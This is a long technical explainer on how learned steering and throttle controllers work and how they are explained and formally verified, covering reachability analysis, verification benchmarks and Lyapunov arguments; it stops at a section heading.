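# Explaining and verifying learned steering and throttle controllers

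## What a learned vehicle controller does and what can be asked of it

A learned vehicle controller is a neural network that turns measurements into steering, throttle or brake commands many times a second. Engineers choose the network's size and shape, which can give it anywhere from a few thousand weights to many millions. A training procedure then sets the weights using recordings of human driving or trial and error in a simulator. Nobody writes a rule for when to turn the wheel, and engineers can rarely recover one by looking at the weights.

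That leaves open why anyone should trust the result. An engineer can find out where a conventional steering law fails by working through it on paper, but can't do this with a network. Good driving on the roads in the network's training data is also weak evidence that it will drive well on other roads. Researchers have given several answers, which partly conflict and are easier to compare once it's clear how the controller works.

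### From sensor to wheel

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, used a model racing car simple enough to follow through a whole control cycle. Ten times a second, a lidar uses laser beams to measure the distance to the walls in several directions. The network takes these distances, 21 of them in most of the experiments, and outputs a steering angle between 15 degrees left and 15 degrees right. The throttle is constant and brings the car to about 2.4 metres per second, at which speed it travels about 24 centimetres between scans. Each steering command therefore affects where the car takes its next scan.

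Control engineers call the car and its motion the plant. The controller and plant form a closed loop, in which each command changes the next measurement, so a small error can grow. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in a camera-based steering network trained at NVIDIA and later known as PilotNet. A network that learns only from attentive human drivers has no examples of a car that is already off course, and it slowly drifts off the road. The NVIDIA team therefore added images that looked as if the car had shifted or turned in its lane, each paired with the steering that would bring it back within two seconds. The turned images mattered as much as the shifted ones. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that in an early trial with only shifted images, a small wheeled robot left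 the path after a few tens of metres.

A full-size automated car usually has several stages between sensor and wheel, together called the driving stack. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the scene, planning picks a trajectory, and control turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) used a test car built this way. The control stage tends to run fastest. In openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance program for ordinary cars, it runs 100 times a second, according to a third-party reading of the code, *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026). On many cars, the electric power steering unit then smooths the steering command before acting on it, which adds delay and non-linear behaviour, as the notes to comma.ai's dataset *comma-steering-control*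 explain.

### Where the network sits

A learned controller can occupy different stretches of this stack, and the choice decides what anyone can later prove or explain about it.

A state-fed controller receives a few numbers, such as distance from the lane centre, heading and speed, and returns a command. In *Machine learning-based steering control for automated vehicles utilizing V2X communication*, Avedisov, He and colleagues (2021) trained one on data from human-driven cars and compared it in simulation with a traditional nonlinear feedback law. Because the inputs are physical quantities, a person can at least plot how the command changes with them.

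A sensor-fed controller receives the raw camera image or lidar scan and returns a command, with no separate perception or planning. PilotNet in its 2016 form is the historical example on full-size cars, though the idea goes back to ALVINN, a small steering network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989. PilotNet had nine layers and about 250 thousand parameters, and about 72 hours of recorded driving were available to train it. Thirty times a second it output 1/r, the inverse of the turning radius r, which passes smoothly through zero when the car goes straight. On a typical drive near NVIDIA's New Jersey office, it steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. In their simulator, Bojarski and colleagues counted each human intervention as six seconds, and at that rate 98% means one intervention every five minutes.

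A trajectory model receives sensor data and outputs a path, which a separate and usually conventional controller then follows. NVIDIA moved PilotNet to this design for reasons given in the 2020 paper. The same steering angle takes a car along different paths depending on the car's geometry, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road. A single angle also does not show where the car is heading next, and engineers found it hard to combine with a separate obstacle detector. By mid-2020 the best version could steer about 500 km on highways between human takeovers, compared with about 10 km for early versions. The change of output was one of several improvements, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to it.

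### What drives on public roads

Models that generate trajectories now drive vehicles carrying passengers. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driver that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and generates trajectories, which a separate onboard layer verifies. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports that the fleet had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. The term "end-to-end" is confusing because it can describe either how a system is trained or how it is structured. Waymo trains its network end to end, with error signals running back through every part, but keeps distinct modules. One reason is that engineers know what each module should produce and can check it separately, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains. EMMA, Waymo's earlier model that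 mapped camera images directly to trajectories and other outputs, remained a research prototype.

Tesla's system is harder to classify. Tesla's *Article 39* page reports nearly 2 billion miles in 2025 for FSD (Supervised), a system that a human driver must watch. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* is one person's notes on slides that Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, showed in October 2025. According to the notes, the network maps about two billion input tokens to two output tokens, "next steering and acceleration". If the notes are accurate, Tesla runs a sensor-fed controller on public roads at a far larger scale than PilotNet. The notes also list interpretability and safety guarantees among the main challenges of going from pixels to control.

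openpilot now relies more on its network. In *openpilot 0.10*, released in 2025, comma.ai stopped using model predictive control for steering and in one mode of speed control. This method repeatedly optimises the next few seconds of motion against a model of the car. The network now predicts the trajectory itself, and hand-written low-level controllers still convert it into steering commands. According to the documentation of batpilot, a related project, the openpilot derivative sunnypilot lets drivers replace the standard steering controller with a network trained on each vehicle's own torque data. This network is a state-fed learned controller used on public roads, though its use is niche. The conventional torque controller remains the default in sunnypilot's *Lateral Control* settings.

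Some newer models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, output a trajectory together with a written trace of the reasoning behind it. eWeek's *Nvidia Built a Self-Driving Car That Can Explain Why It's Braking* reported that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would run Alpamayo beside a classical backup system from early 2026. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page describes Alpamayo as a teacher model from which carmakers distil smaller onboard models, so the car may run one of those instead.

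The networks that have driven many miles on real roads are mostly very large. The networks in Ivanov and colleagues' proofs had at most about 250 neurons and drove a model car down a hallway. Much of the disagreement about whether to trust learned controllers comes from this difference in scale.

### The car as equations

To prove anything about a closed loop one needs equations for the plant. The usual starting point is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and ignores tyre forces. In the version that Ivanov and colleagues fitted to their car, a dot over a symbol means its rate of change:

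ẋ = v cos(θ + β)

ẏ = v sin(θ + β)

v̇ = −cₐv + cₐcₘ(u − cₕ)

θ̇ = (v cos β / L) tan δ

β = arctan(l₂ tan δ / L), with L = l₁ + l₂

| Symbol | Meaning | Value on the model car |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | position of the car on the ground | state |
| v | speed | state |
| θ | heading, the direction in which the car points | state |
| β | slip angle between heading and direction of travel | set to 0 |
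| δ | steering angle, the network's output | −15° to 15° |
| u | throttle input | 16, constant |
| l₁, l₂ | distance from centre of mass to front and to rear | 0.225 m each |
| L | wheelbase | 0.45 m |
| cₐ | acceleration constant | 1.633 |
| cₘ | motor constant | 0.2 |
| cₕ | hysteresis constant, the throttle offset below which the motor gives no drive | 4 |

In the speed equation, speed stops changing when v = cₘ(u − cₕ) = 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 metres per second, which matches the top speed given earlier. With β at zero, the heading equation gives a turning radius of L / tan δ, so at full lock the car turns in a circle of radius 1.7 metres.

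The team set β to zero to simplify the proof, because most verification tools for such systems cannot handle the arctangent in the formula for β. At 15 degrees of steering, the formula would give a slip angle of about 7.6 degrees, which seems too large to ignore, but the team saw no significant loss in the model's predictions. The kinematic model tracks a car reasonably well below about 5 metres per second. At road speeds, tyre forces matter, and engineers need larger models whose parameters are harder to measure.

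### A law with two gains and a network with three units

Suppose the task is to follow a straight lane at constant speed. Let e be the car's distance to the left of the lane centre, in metres, and ψ its heading relative to the lane, in radians and positive to the left. A classical steering law is

δ = −k₁e − k₂ψ

where k₁ and k₂ are two fixed numbers, the gains. With k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 0.95, every 10 centimetres of offset adds 2.9 degrees of steering back towards the centre, and every degree of heading error adds 0.95 degrees. That is a complete description of the controller.

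Its behaviour follows on paper too. For small angles the bicycle model reduces to ė = vψ and ψ̇ = vδ/L. Putting the steering law into these two equations gives

ë + (vk₂/L)ė + (v²k₁/L)e = 0

which is the equation of a damped spring. If both gains are positive, the offset dies away at any forward speed. If in addition k₂ is at least 2√(k₁L), a car that starts parallel to the lane never swings past the centre. On the model car 2√(k₁L) is 0.949, so the chosen gains just qualify, and a 20-centimetre offset shrinks to less than one centimetre in two seconds. The calculation assumes small angles, an immediate response from the steering and a command that updates continuously.

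Now let a network do the job. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, written max(0, s). With one layer of n such units the steering command is

δ = b + Σⱼ wⱼ max(0, aⱼe + cⱼψ + dⱼ)

where j runs from 1 to n, and training sets b and all the wⱼ, aⱼ, cⱼ and dⱼ. Each unit switches on along a straight line in the plane of e and ψ. The lines cut the plane into regions, and inside any one region the network is exactly a two-gain law plus a constant. Locally, then, it is as readable as the classical controller. The difficulty is the number of regions, which can reach 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2: 137 for 16 units and 2,081 for 64. A second layer subdivides them again. A network with two inputs and two layers of 64 units has 4,417 weights. Checking each region separately would not settle the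 matter either, because the car crosses from one region into another, and a set of laws that are each stable can still add up to an unstable loop.

Three units are enough to hide a fault. Write z = 0.5e + 0.95ψ and take

δ = max(0, −z) − max(0, z) + 2 max(0, e − 0.3)

The first two terms together equal −z, the classical law above. The third is zero until the car is more than 30 centimetres left of centre, so a test drive that stays within 30 centimetres of centre would match the classical controller exactly. But a car that starts 45 centimetres to the left and parallel to the lane receives a command of 4.3 degrees further left and leaves the lane. A reader can spot the bad term in the written formula, but nobody would spot it among thousands of trained weights.

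### Explanation and guarantee

Bojarski and colleagues ended their 2016 paper with two different requests, one for ways to verify the network's robustness and one for better ways to visualise its internal steps.

An explanation tells a person why the controller made a particular decision, or a class of similar decisions. It is faithful if it names what actually produced the decision, whether or not it sounds plausible. Kenny and colleagues rebuilt the last layers of a planning network so that its choice of trajectory had to pass through units with names such as "Approaching stopped vehicle". On a closed course, the car kept braking beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The units indicated a stopped vehicle, although none was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car braked at the same spot again, which showed that the units had given the faithful explanation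 even though the driver's was plausible.

A guarantee is a statement about a whole set of states: for every state in this set, this property holds. For a closed loop it usually takes the form

for every starting state in X₀ and every time t from 0 to T, the state at time t lies outside U

where X₀ is the set of allowed starting states, T the length of time covered and U the set of unsafe states. X₀, T and U together make up the specification. In the hallway study X₀ was a 20-centimetre band in the middle of the corridor, T was 7 seconds, and U was every position within 0.3 metres of a wall. The guarantee is also relative to a model, which here consisted of the bicycle equations and a formula for the distance each lidar beam should report. It is silent about an eighth second, and about a glass door that deflects a beam.

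A method for establishing guarantees is sound if, given its model, it never declares an unsafe system safe. A sound method may still fail to prove a safe system safe, often because its approximations grow too coarse or it runs out of computing time. Ivanov and colleagues stopped the proof attempt for one of their networks after ten hours without a result. But that network never hit a wall in ten real runs with most reflective surfaces covered. A missing proof is some reason for caution, but it does not show that the controller is dangerous.

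Meeting one request does not meet the other. In tests, the car that braked for the phantom vehicle also stopped every time it met a cyclist. But the safety driver noticed that the readout for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%, and began to engage the system at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the readout was accurate and the planner was unsafe. The planning network lacked suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit the rider, and a rule-based backup had stopped the car.

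The hallway networks show the reverse. Several have been proved to keep the modelled car away from the walls, including some with two layers of 64 units, or 5,633 weights each. These units use the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function, because the proof tool did not accept ReLU. The proof does not explain why such a network steers nine degrees right at a particular point in a corner, and nobody can find the reason by reading the weights.

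Researchers disagree about whether a learned controller can offer both high performance and fine-grained explanation. Bojarski and colleagues thought in 2020 that high performance inevitably meant losing fine-grained explanation, because driving itself is complex. They based this judgement on their experience with camera-based road following. It applies less to a controller that takes the vehicle's state as input and only has to hold a lane, since a simple controller with two gains already does that well.

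Five approaches to earning trust follow from these requests. The first is to keep the network and prove its guarantee mathematically, for instance by computing a reachable set, meaning all the states the closed loop can get into. The second is to replace the network with a simpler surrogate controller, such as a decision tree, or to approximate it with one. The third is to leave the network as it is and explain its decisions to drivers, engineers or investigators. The fourth is to accept that nobody fully understands the network and guard it with a separate, simpler component that can overrule it on the road, as Waymo's validation layer and the backup in the cyclist tests are meant to do. The fifth is to test how the finished car behaves in simulation, on tracks and in traffic, and judge it by the results.

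## Proof by computing every state the car can reach

A test drive or simulation follows one path from one starting state. A controller can do well on every path engineers have tried and badly on a path between two of them, as the three-unit network with the hidden fault does once the car starts 45 centimetres from the lane centre. That fault covers a wide region, so a few more tests would find it. Suppose instead that a controller fails only in a region covering one thirty-second of the range of each of four state variables. Because 32⁴ is about a million, the region fills about a millionth of the starting set, and 10,000 random simulations have roughly a 1% chance of hitting it. Even three million runs without a failure would only let a tester claim, with 95% confidence, that at most one start in a million fails.

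Some researchers find that kind of claim too weak for a car and want a proof that covers the whole set. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, hold that techniques to guarantee closed-loop behaviour must exist before anyone deploys neural networks on safety-critical systems. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, name autonomous driving among the settings where good empirical performance is not enough. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, point out that no finite number of simulations can show that every trajectory from a set meets a specification.

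### From one set to the next

Reachability analysis replaces the single path with a set. Write X₀ for the set of starting states and f for one control period of the closed loop, network and plant together. The reachable sets then follow from a recursion:

R₀ = X₀, Rₖ₊₁ = f(Rₖ)

A tool works through it like this:

1. Describe the starting set, usually as a box with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable.
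2. Bound the commands that the network can output over the current set.
3. Push the set and those commands through the plant equations for one control period, during which each command stays fixed.
4. Enlarge the result enough to cover every approximation error from steps 2 and 3.
5. Check whether the result overlaps the unsafe set U. If it does not, make it the current set and go back to step 2, until the time horizon T runs out.

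If the task is to arrive somewhere, the tool also checks that the last set lies entirely inside the goal.

Nobody can compute the exact sets for a nonlinear car with a network of useful size, so the tools compute over-approximations, which contain the true sets and are usually larger. The method is sound by induction. The first computed set contains every starting state. If one computed set contains every state the car can be in at that time, and steps 2 to 4 never drop a state, then the next set contains every state the car can be in one period later. So if no computed set touches U, no trajectory does. An overlap with U doesn't prove that the car can reach U, because the overlap may consist entirely of unreachable states that the tool added.

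In step 3, some tools treat the plant in discrete time and bound the car's state only at the instants when the network issues a new command. At 30 metres per second and ten commands a second, the car travels three metres between those instants. Tools that work in continuous time also bound the motion between commands, which takes more computation.

### The link between state and command

Most of the difficulty lies in keeping the added states few. A one-line plant shows how they get in. Let the next state be

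x⁺ = x + 0.5u

where the controller is u = −x and x starts anywhere in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to compute with sets, replaces each quantity by its lowest and highest value. The command u then lies in [−1, 1], half of it lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and adding the two intervals puts x⁺ in [−1.5, 1.5]. But x⁺ is really x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5].

The system could reach 1.5 only if x = 1 and u = 1 together, but at x = 1 the controller always outputs −1. The interval for u was exactly right, but the calculation didn't track which command goes with which state. The error compounds with each step, and after ten steps the intervals have grown to about ±58 while the true set has shrunk to about ±0.001, so an excellent controller appears to diverge.

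Everett and colleagues trace the looseness of some earlier tools to this mistake, because those tools bounded all possible commands first and then applied the extreme commands at every state. A tool can avoid this by keeping the command as an expression in x and substituting numbers only at the end. If it keeps u = −x in symbols, it gets 0.5x and the exact answer. A trained network rarely equals such a simple formula, but the tool can often prove that it stays close to one. Suppose the network's output always lies between −x − 0.1 and −x + 0.1. Then x⁺ lies within 0.05 of 0.5x, and the computed set is [−0.55, 0.55], which is only slightly too large.

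### Bounding the network

Finding such a formula is the job of linear relaxation, which a family of algorithms called CROWN carries out. Take one ReLU unit, max(0, s), whose weighted sum s can range from l to h over the current set. If l is at least zero, the unit simply passes s on. If h is at most zero, it outputs zero. Only a unit that can go either way causes trouble, and for that unit two straight lines enclose the bent function:

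a·s ≤ max(0, s) ≤ h(s − l)/(h − l), for any slope a between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the function. The lower line passes through the corner, and its slope can be chosen. To bound the whole network, the tool starts at the output and works back layer by layer, replacing each unit with one of its lines. Li and colleagues' rule for an upper bound is to use the upper line where a unit's weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. One such pass takes about as much computation as one gradient calculation in training.

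The controller u = −x is also a two-unit network, u = max(0, −x) − max(0, x), so the method can be tried on it by hand. For x in [−1, 1], both sums range over [−1, 1], and the rule gives

u ≤ 0.5(1 − x) − a·x

Putting this into the plant equation gives x⁺ ≤ 0.25 + (0.75 − 0.5a)x, and a matching lower bound follows by symmetry. The next state lies within ±1 for a = 0, within ±0.75 for a = 0.5, and within ±0.5 for a = 1, which is the exact range. Because the bound depends on the slope a, a widely used variant called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient steps. The best slope also depends on which quantity the tool is bounding. Here, a = 0 gives the tightest bound on the command alone, u ≤ 1 compared with u ≤ 2 for a = 1, but the loosest bound on the next state of the closed loop.

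Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, put the network and plant into a single computation graph. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, also encloses the plant's nonlinear terms between linear bounds, so it can propagate bounds through many control periods at once without resetting to a box after each one.

A zonotope keeps the link between variables in another way. It writes every variable as a centre plus multiples of shared factors, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. Take the model car at 2.4 metres per second with ten commands a second, starting up to 20 centimetres from the lane centre and up to 0.1 radians off its heading:

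e = 0.2β₁, ψ = 0.1β₂

Over this set, the sum e − 0.3 in the network's faulty third unit stays between −0.5 and −0.1, so the unit is provably off and the network equals the classical steering law δ = −0.1β₁ − 0.095β₂. After one control period, the heading error is ψ + 0.533δ = −0.053β₁ + 0.049β₂, which stays within ±0.103 radians. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of ±0.204, nearly twice as wide. If the starting set extended to 50 centimetres, the tool could no longer prove that the third unit is off, and the calculation would include the fault even if nobody had suspected it.

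When a unit could be active or inactive, the tool replaces it with a line and adds a new factor for the error. The number of factors therefore grows at every layer and every step, and the tool must occasionally merge some, which enlarges the set again. Plain zonotopes also have flat sides, whereas the states of a turning car spread out along a curve. A polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of the factors. For instance, the pair (β, β²) traces a parabola exactly, while a plain zonotope can only enclose it in a flat-sided region.

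Taylor models handle curvature as well. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, define one as a polynomial approximation of a function together with an interval that certainly contains the error over a given domain. For a heading θ between −0.2 and 0.2 radians, cos θ is 1 − θ²/2 plus an error between 0 and 0.00007. Adding two Taylor models adds their polynomials and their error intervals. Multiplying (p₁, I₁) by (p₂, I₂) gives the polynomial p₁p₂ and the error

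B(p₁)·I₂ + B(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂

where B(p) is an interval containing all values of p. The polynomials are written in terms of the starting state, so the tool knows throughout how the present state depends on where the car began. The error intervals carry no such information. They pass from one multiplication to the next and usually limit how long a proof can run.

Raising the degree of a Taylor polynomial can increase its error. Xie and Alanwar approximated the sigmoid, a smooth unit whose output runs from 0 to 1, over inputs from −4 to 4. A Taylor polynomial of degree 4 was wrong by up to 0.82, and one of degree 8 by up to 2.1, twice the full range of the function. A Taylor series is built around one point, and for this function it converges only within a distance π of that point. Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole interval at once, had errors of 0.031 and 0.0018 at the same degrees.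 On some closed loops, switching to Chebyshev polynomials made a failed proof succeed. They have this advantage when the sets are wide, but not when the plant equations are themselves polynomials.

### Splitting the set

All of these bounds get tighter as the set gets smaller, so a tool that fails on the whole starting set can split it and try each piece. In the one-line example, splitting [−1, 1] at zero makes the linear relaxation bound exact, because on each half one unit is always on, the other is always off, and the network equals −x. Interval arithmetic needs 20 equal pieces to tighten its bound to ±0.55.

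Branch-and-bound automates this. It bounds the current piece, discards it if the bound proves the property, and otherwise cuts it in two and continues. Verification succeeds when no pieces remain. The verifier α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. A common rule is to cut along the variable with the largest product of width and coefficient in the linear bound. CLIPPER can also cut the set of states that the car reaches partway through the horizon. With each method limited to 96 pieces, cutting these intermediate sets as well gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than cutting only the starting set.

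But the work of splitting grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing the range of each of four variables into twenty pieces produces 160,000 combinations to check. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) names this curse of dimensionality as a central weakness of reachability analysis, and tries to reduce the work by combining the forward calculation with one that runs backward from the goal or the unsafe set.

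### Early tools and an emergency brake

Before these methods matured, researchers combined existing tools for plants with existing tools for networks. Verisig, which Ivanov and colleagues used for the hallway car, turns the network into part of the plant. The hyperbolic tangent y satisfies the differential equation y′ = 1 − y², so Verisig can rewrite a layer of these units as equations that Flow*, a conventional Taylor-model tool, can solve. A ReLU has a corner and satisfies no such equation, so the hallway networks used smooth units. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that the early combinations often had large over-approximation errors.

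An emergency-braking study shows how much the choice of set can matter. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) trained a ReLU network by trial and error to stop a car in front of an obstacle. They fitted a linear, discrete-time model of the car to data from the CARLA driving simulator. Safety required the time to collision, which depends on distance, speed and acceleration, to stay above a threshold determined by the car's physical characteristics.

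The tool NNV represents states as star sets. A star set resembles a zonotope, except that linear inequalities can restrict its factors jointly. This suits ReLU networks well. At each unit whose weighted sum can be positive or negative, NNV splits the star into a part for each sign and sets the output to zero on the negative part. Each piece of the command set keeps the exact inequalities of the states that produce it, so for a linear plant the next state set is exact too. However, the number of stars keeps growing. A mode that needs less computation encloses them in a single convex set after every step.

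With this method, the team found the whole region of starting conditions from which they could guarantee safe braking. An older method based on polyhedra could not prove the property for the same network and car model, because it lost the link between state and command and its errors grew too large within the horizon. However, the result depended on a linear plant and on a model fitted to a simulator instead of a vehicle.

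### The 2026 competition

The developers of these tools have compared them every year since 2019 in ARCH-COMP, a "friendly competition" with a category for closed loops that contain neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. NNV took part in 2025 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*) but not in 2026.

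- CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes for the network. It first simulates random runs to look for a violation and attempts a proof only if it finds none.
- CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, joins CROWN's linear bounds on the network to Flow*'s Taylor models of the plant, and splits the starting set when necessary.
- JuliaReach, from a group in Denmark, Mexico and Uruguay, uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant.
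- immrax, from Georgia Tech, builds a larger system whose single trajectory encloses all trajectories of the original. It assumes that the network updates its command continuously, whereas in the benchmarks each command stays fixed for one control period.

Two of the benchmarks concern cars directly. In the adaptive cruise control task, a network with five layers of 20 neurons each sets the acceleration of the following car ten times a second. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, its own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. Both cars are travelling at 30 to 32.2 metres per second when the lead car receives a braking command of −2 metres per second squared. The tool must show that for the next five seconds the gap never falls below

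10 + 1.4v

where v is the speed of the following car. The lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 metres and the follower between 10 and 11, so the gap is at least 79 metres. At 30.2 metres per second the required gap is 52.3 metres. All four tools proved the property, in times from 0.12 to 3.2 seconds.

This proof covers a continuous range of starting states, but the task is easy. According to the benchmark's equations, the lead car travels about 21 metres less over the five seconds than it would have without braking. A follower that held 30.2 metres per second would still have a gap of about 67 metres at the end. To violate the specification, the network would have to command an acceleration of nearly 1 metre per second squared throughout. The proof rules out such a gross error everywhere in the starting set, but it shows little about how well the network brakes when it has to.

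The unicycle benchmark asks more of the controller. The plant is a simplified car whose speed and turning rate the network controls directly:

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = u₂, v̇ = u₁ + w

with a tiny disturbance w of at most 0.0001. The network has one hidden layer of 500 neurons and issues a command every 0.2 seconds. Within ten seconds it must bring the car from about (9.5, −4.5) into a small box around the origin, nearly at rest and pointing along the x-axis. The starting set measures 0.05 by 0.05 in position, 0.01 radians in heading and 0.01 in speed. If the unit of length is the metre, that is a five-centimetre square.

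CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved it in 7 to 11 seconds. JuliaReach had to split even this small set into 21 boxes, because in simulation the car enters the goal only at the last moment. JuliaReach also modelled the disturbance as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that varies during the drive.

The table gives results for these two tasks and some harder ones. A time alone means the tool proved the property, and a dash means the report lists no result.

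| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.12 s | 0.49 s |
| Unicycle car | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | – | 7.1 s |
| Robot navigation, robustly trained network | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 32.6 s | 7.6 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary network | 412 s | 135 s | – | not proved |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | unknown | 67 s | – | 825 s |
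| Double pendulum, "more robust" network | violated | violated | – | violated |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |

In both navigation rows, a robot has to pass an obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds. Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, but one learned from whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA proved that network safe about 180 times faster than the ordinary one. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 25 pieces for the set-trained network and 640 for the ordinary one. Engineers can therefore make a proof much easier through the training method they choose.

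One failing trajectory is enough to disprove a specification, but a proof has to cover every trajectory, so CORA simulates first. On the double pendulum, the "more robust" network fails its specification when the pendulum starts at the upper corner of the starting set, and simulating a single trajectory from there shows this in seconds. The "less robust" network has a different specification, which it meets, but JuliaReach needed almost 14 minutes and 72 pieces to prove it.

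### What a verdict covers

Each of these proofs covers a fixed time, ten seconds for the unicycle and five for the cruise controller. They could in principle run longer, but the error intervals grow with each step. If the final set fits inside the starting set, the same proof applies again from there and can be repeated indefinitely. This does not work for a car that has just braked behind another, because its final states lie outside the starting set. Lyapunov and barrier functions remove the time limit by a different argument.

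The starting sets are small for the same reason. Covering a ten-metre square, every heading and speeds up to two metres per second would take about five billion boxes the size of the unicycle's starting set. At seven seconds per box, one machine would need over a thousand years. Many of the boxes could probably be larger, and the work divides easily among machines, so this figure overstates the time needed. Even so, a proof for one benchmark is far from covering a car park. Tools often get a proof only by shrinking the starting set further. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property after reducing each side of the set to a hundredth of its length, and CORA handled a pole balancing on a cart after reducing each side to 40%.

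The networks are also small. Sasaki and colleagues note that none of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. PilotNet was already far larger in 2016, and its input was an image. Exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. Between 2025 and 2026, the sets of proved, violated and unknown benchmark instances hardly changed, although JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several instances. The docking task, whose safety limit is a nonlinear formula, remained unsolved for another year.

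Xie and Alanwar stress that an "unknown" verdict carries no information about safety, so a regulator who treated it as a pass would have no guarantee. CORA returned "unknown" for the less robust pendulum network after 5.6 seconds, but two other tools proved the same network safe. A regulator who treated CORA's verdict as a failure would have rejected a controller that meets its specification.

Even a firm verdict can depend on seemingly minor details of the set-up. In ARCH-COMP, three tools proved the single pendulum benchmark with a network that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Under immrax's assumption of continuous updates, the same network violates the specification, and a simulated run confirms the violation. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with one straight-line step per control period, and the specification fails in that version too. Their comparison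 of six tools on these discrete-time tasks gives a different ranking from ARCH-COMP's. CLIPPER handled 10 of 12 tasks and CORA handled 8. CROWN-Reach returned no proof for the cruise control task, which it proves in 2.9 seconds in continuous time. These results don't contradict each other, because each applies to a different set of equations. Reachability analysis assumes that the equations it is given describe the real car.

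The case for exhaustive proof is therefore strongest for controllers that take a few physical quantities as input and perform a short, well-defined manoeuvre. For these, the tools now finish in seconds and cover more starting states than any test programme could. Requiring such proof before a car may drive at all would exclude every camera-fed network on public roads today. Anyone who insists on proof has to accept that or build cars in which the part that needs proving is small.

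## Proof by Lyapunov and barrier functions

Reachability proofs compute one reachable set after another, so they cover only a fixed time. A Lyapunov or barrier function removes that limit. It assigns a number to every state, and the engineer proves an inequality about how that number changes over a single control period. If the inequality holds throughout a region that the car cannot leave, it holds in every later period too.

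### A number that falls

Let e be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, and suppose a network commands a sideways speed u ten times a second:

e⁺ = e + 0.1u

Suppose also that a verifier has shown the network to stay close to the simple law u = −e, in the sense that

|u + e| ≤ 0.2|e|

for every e between −1 and 1. If e is positive, u lies between −1.2e and −0.8e, so the next error lies between 0.88e and 0.92e. The same holds in mirror image on the other side of the lane. Now take V(e) = e². Its next value is at most 0.92² = 0.8464 times the present one, so V falls by at least 15% each step. The error after k steps is at most 0.92ᵏ times the starting error, and a car that starts 20 centimetres off is within one centimetre after 36 steps, or 3.6 seconds. It also never leaves the interval on which the bound holds.

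The argument uses nothing about the network except the bound. If engineers retrain the network, they only have to check the bound again.

In general, write g(x) for the state one control period after x, and x* for the target. A Lyapunov function V satisfies

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in S

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 (0.15 in the example) and S is forward invariant, meaning that a car that starts in S stays in S. Every trajectory from S then converges to the target. The full set of states from which the closed loop converges is its region of attraction, and S is the part that the proof covers.

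A network verifier works on boxes, whereas S usually has a curved boundary. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore fix a box B around the target, define S as the part of B where V is below a threshold ρ, and check this condition for every x in B:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) lies in B

A state in S has V below ρ, and its successor has a lower V and still lies in B, so the successor is in S too. Earlier methods required the decrease over all of B, then certified only the largest level set of V that fits inside B. In a two-dimensional version of the example above, with B a square and u = −x, those methods certify the inscribed disc, which is 79% of the square, while the new condition certifies the whole square. The difference grows with the number of variables, and in six dimensions the inscribed ball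 fills only 8% of the cube.

### Adding the heading

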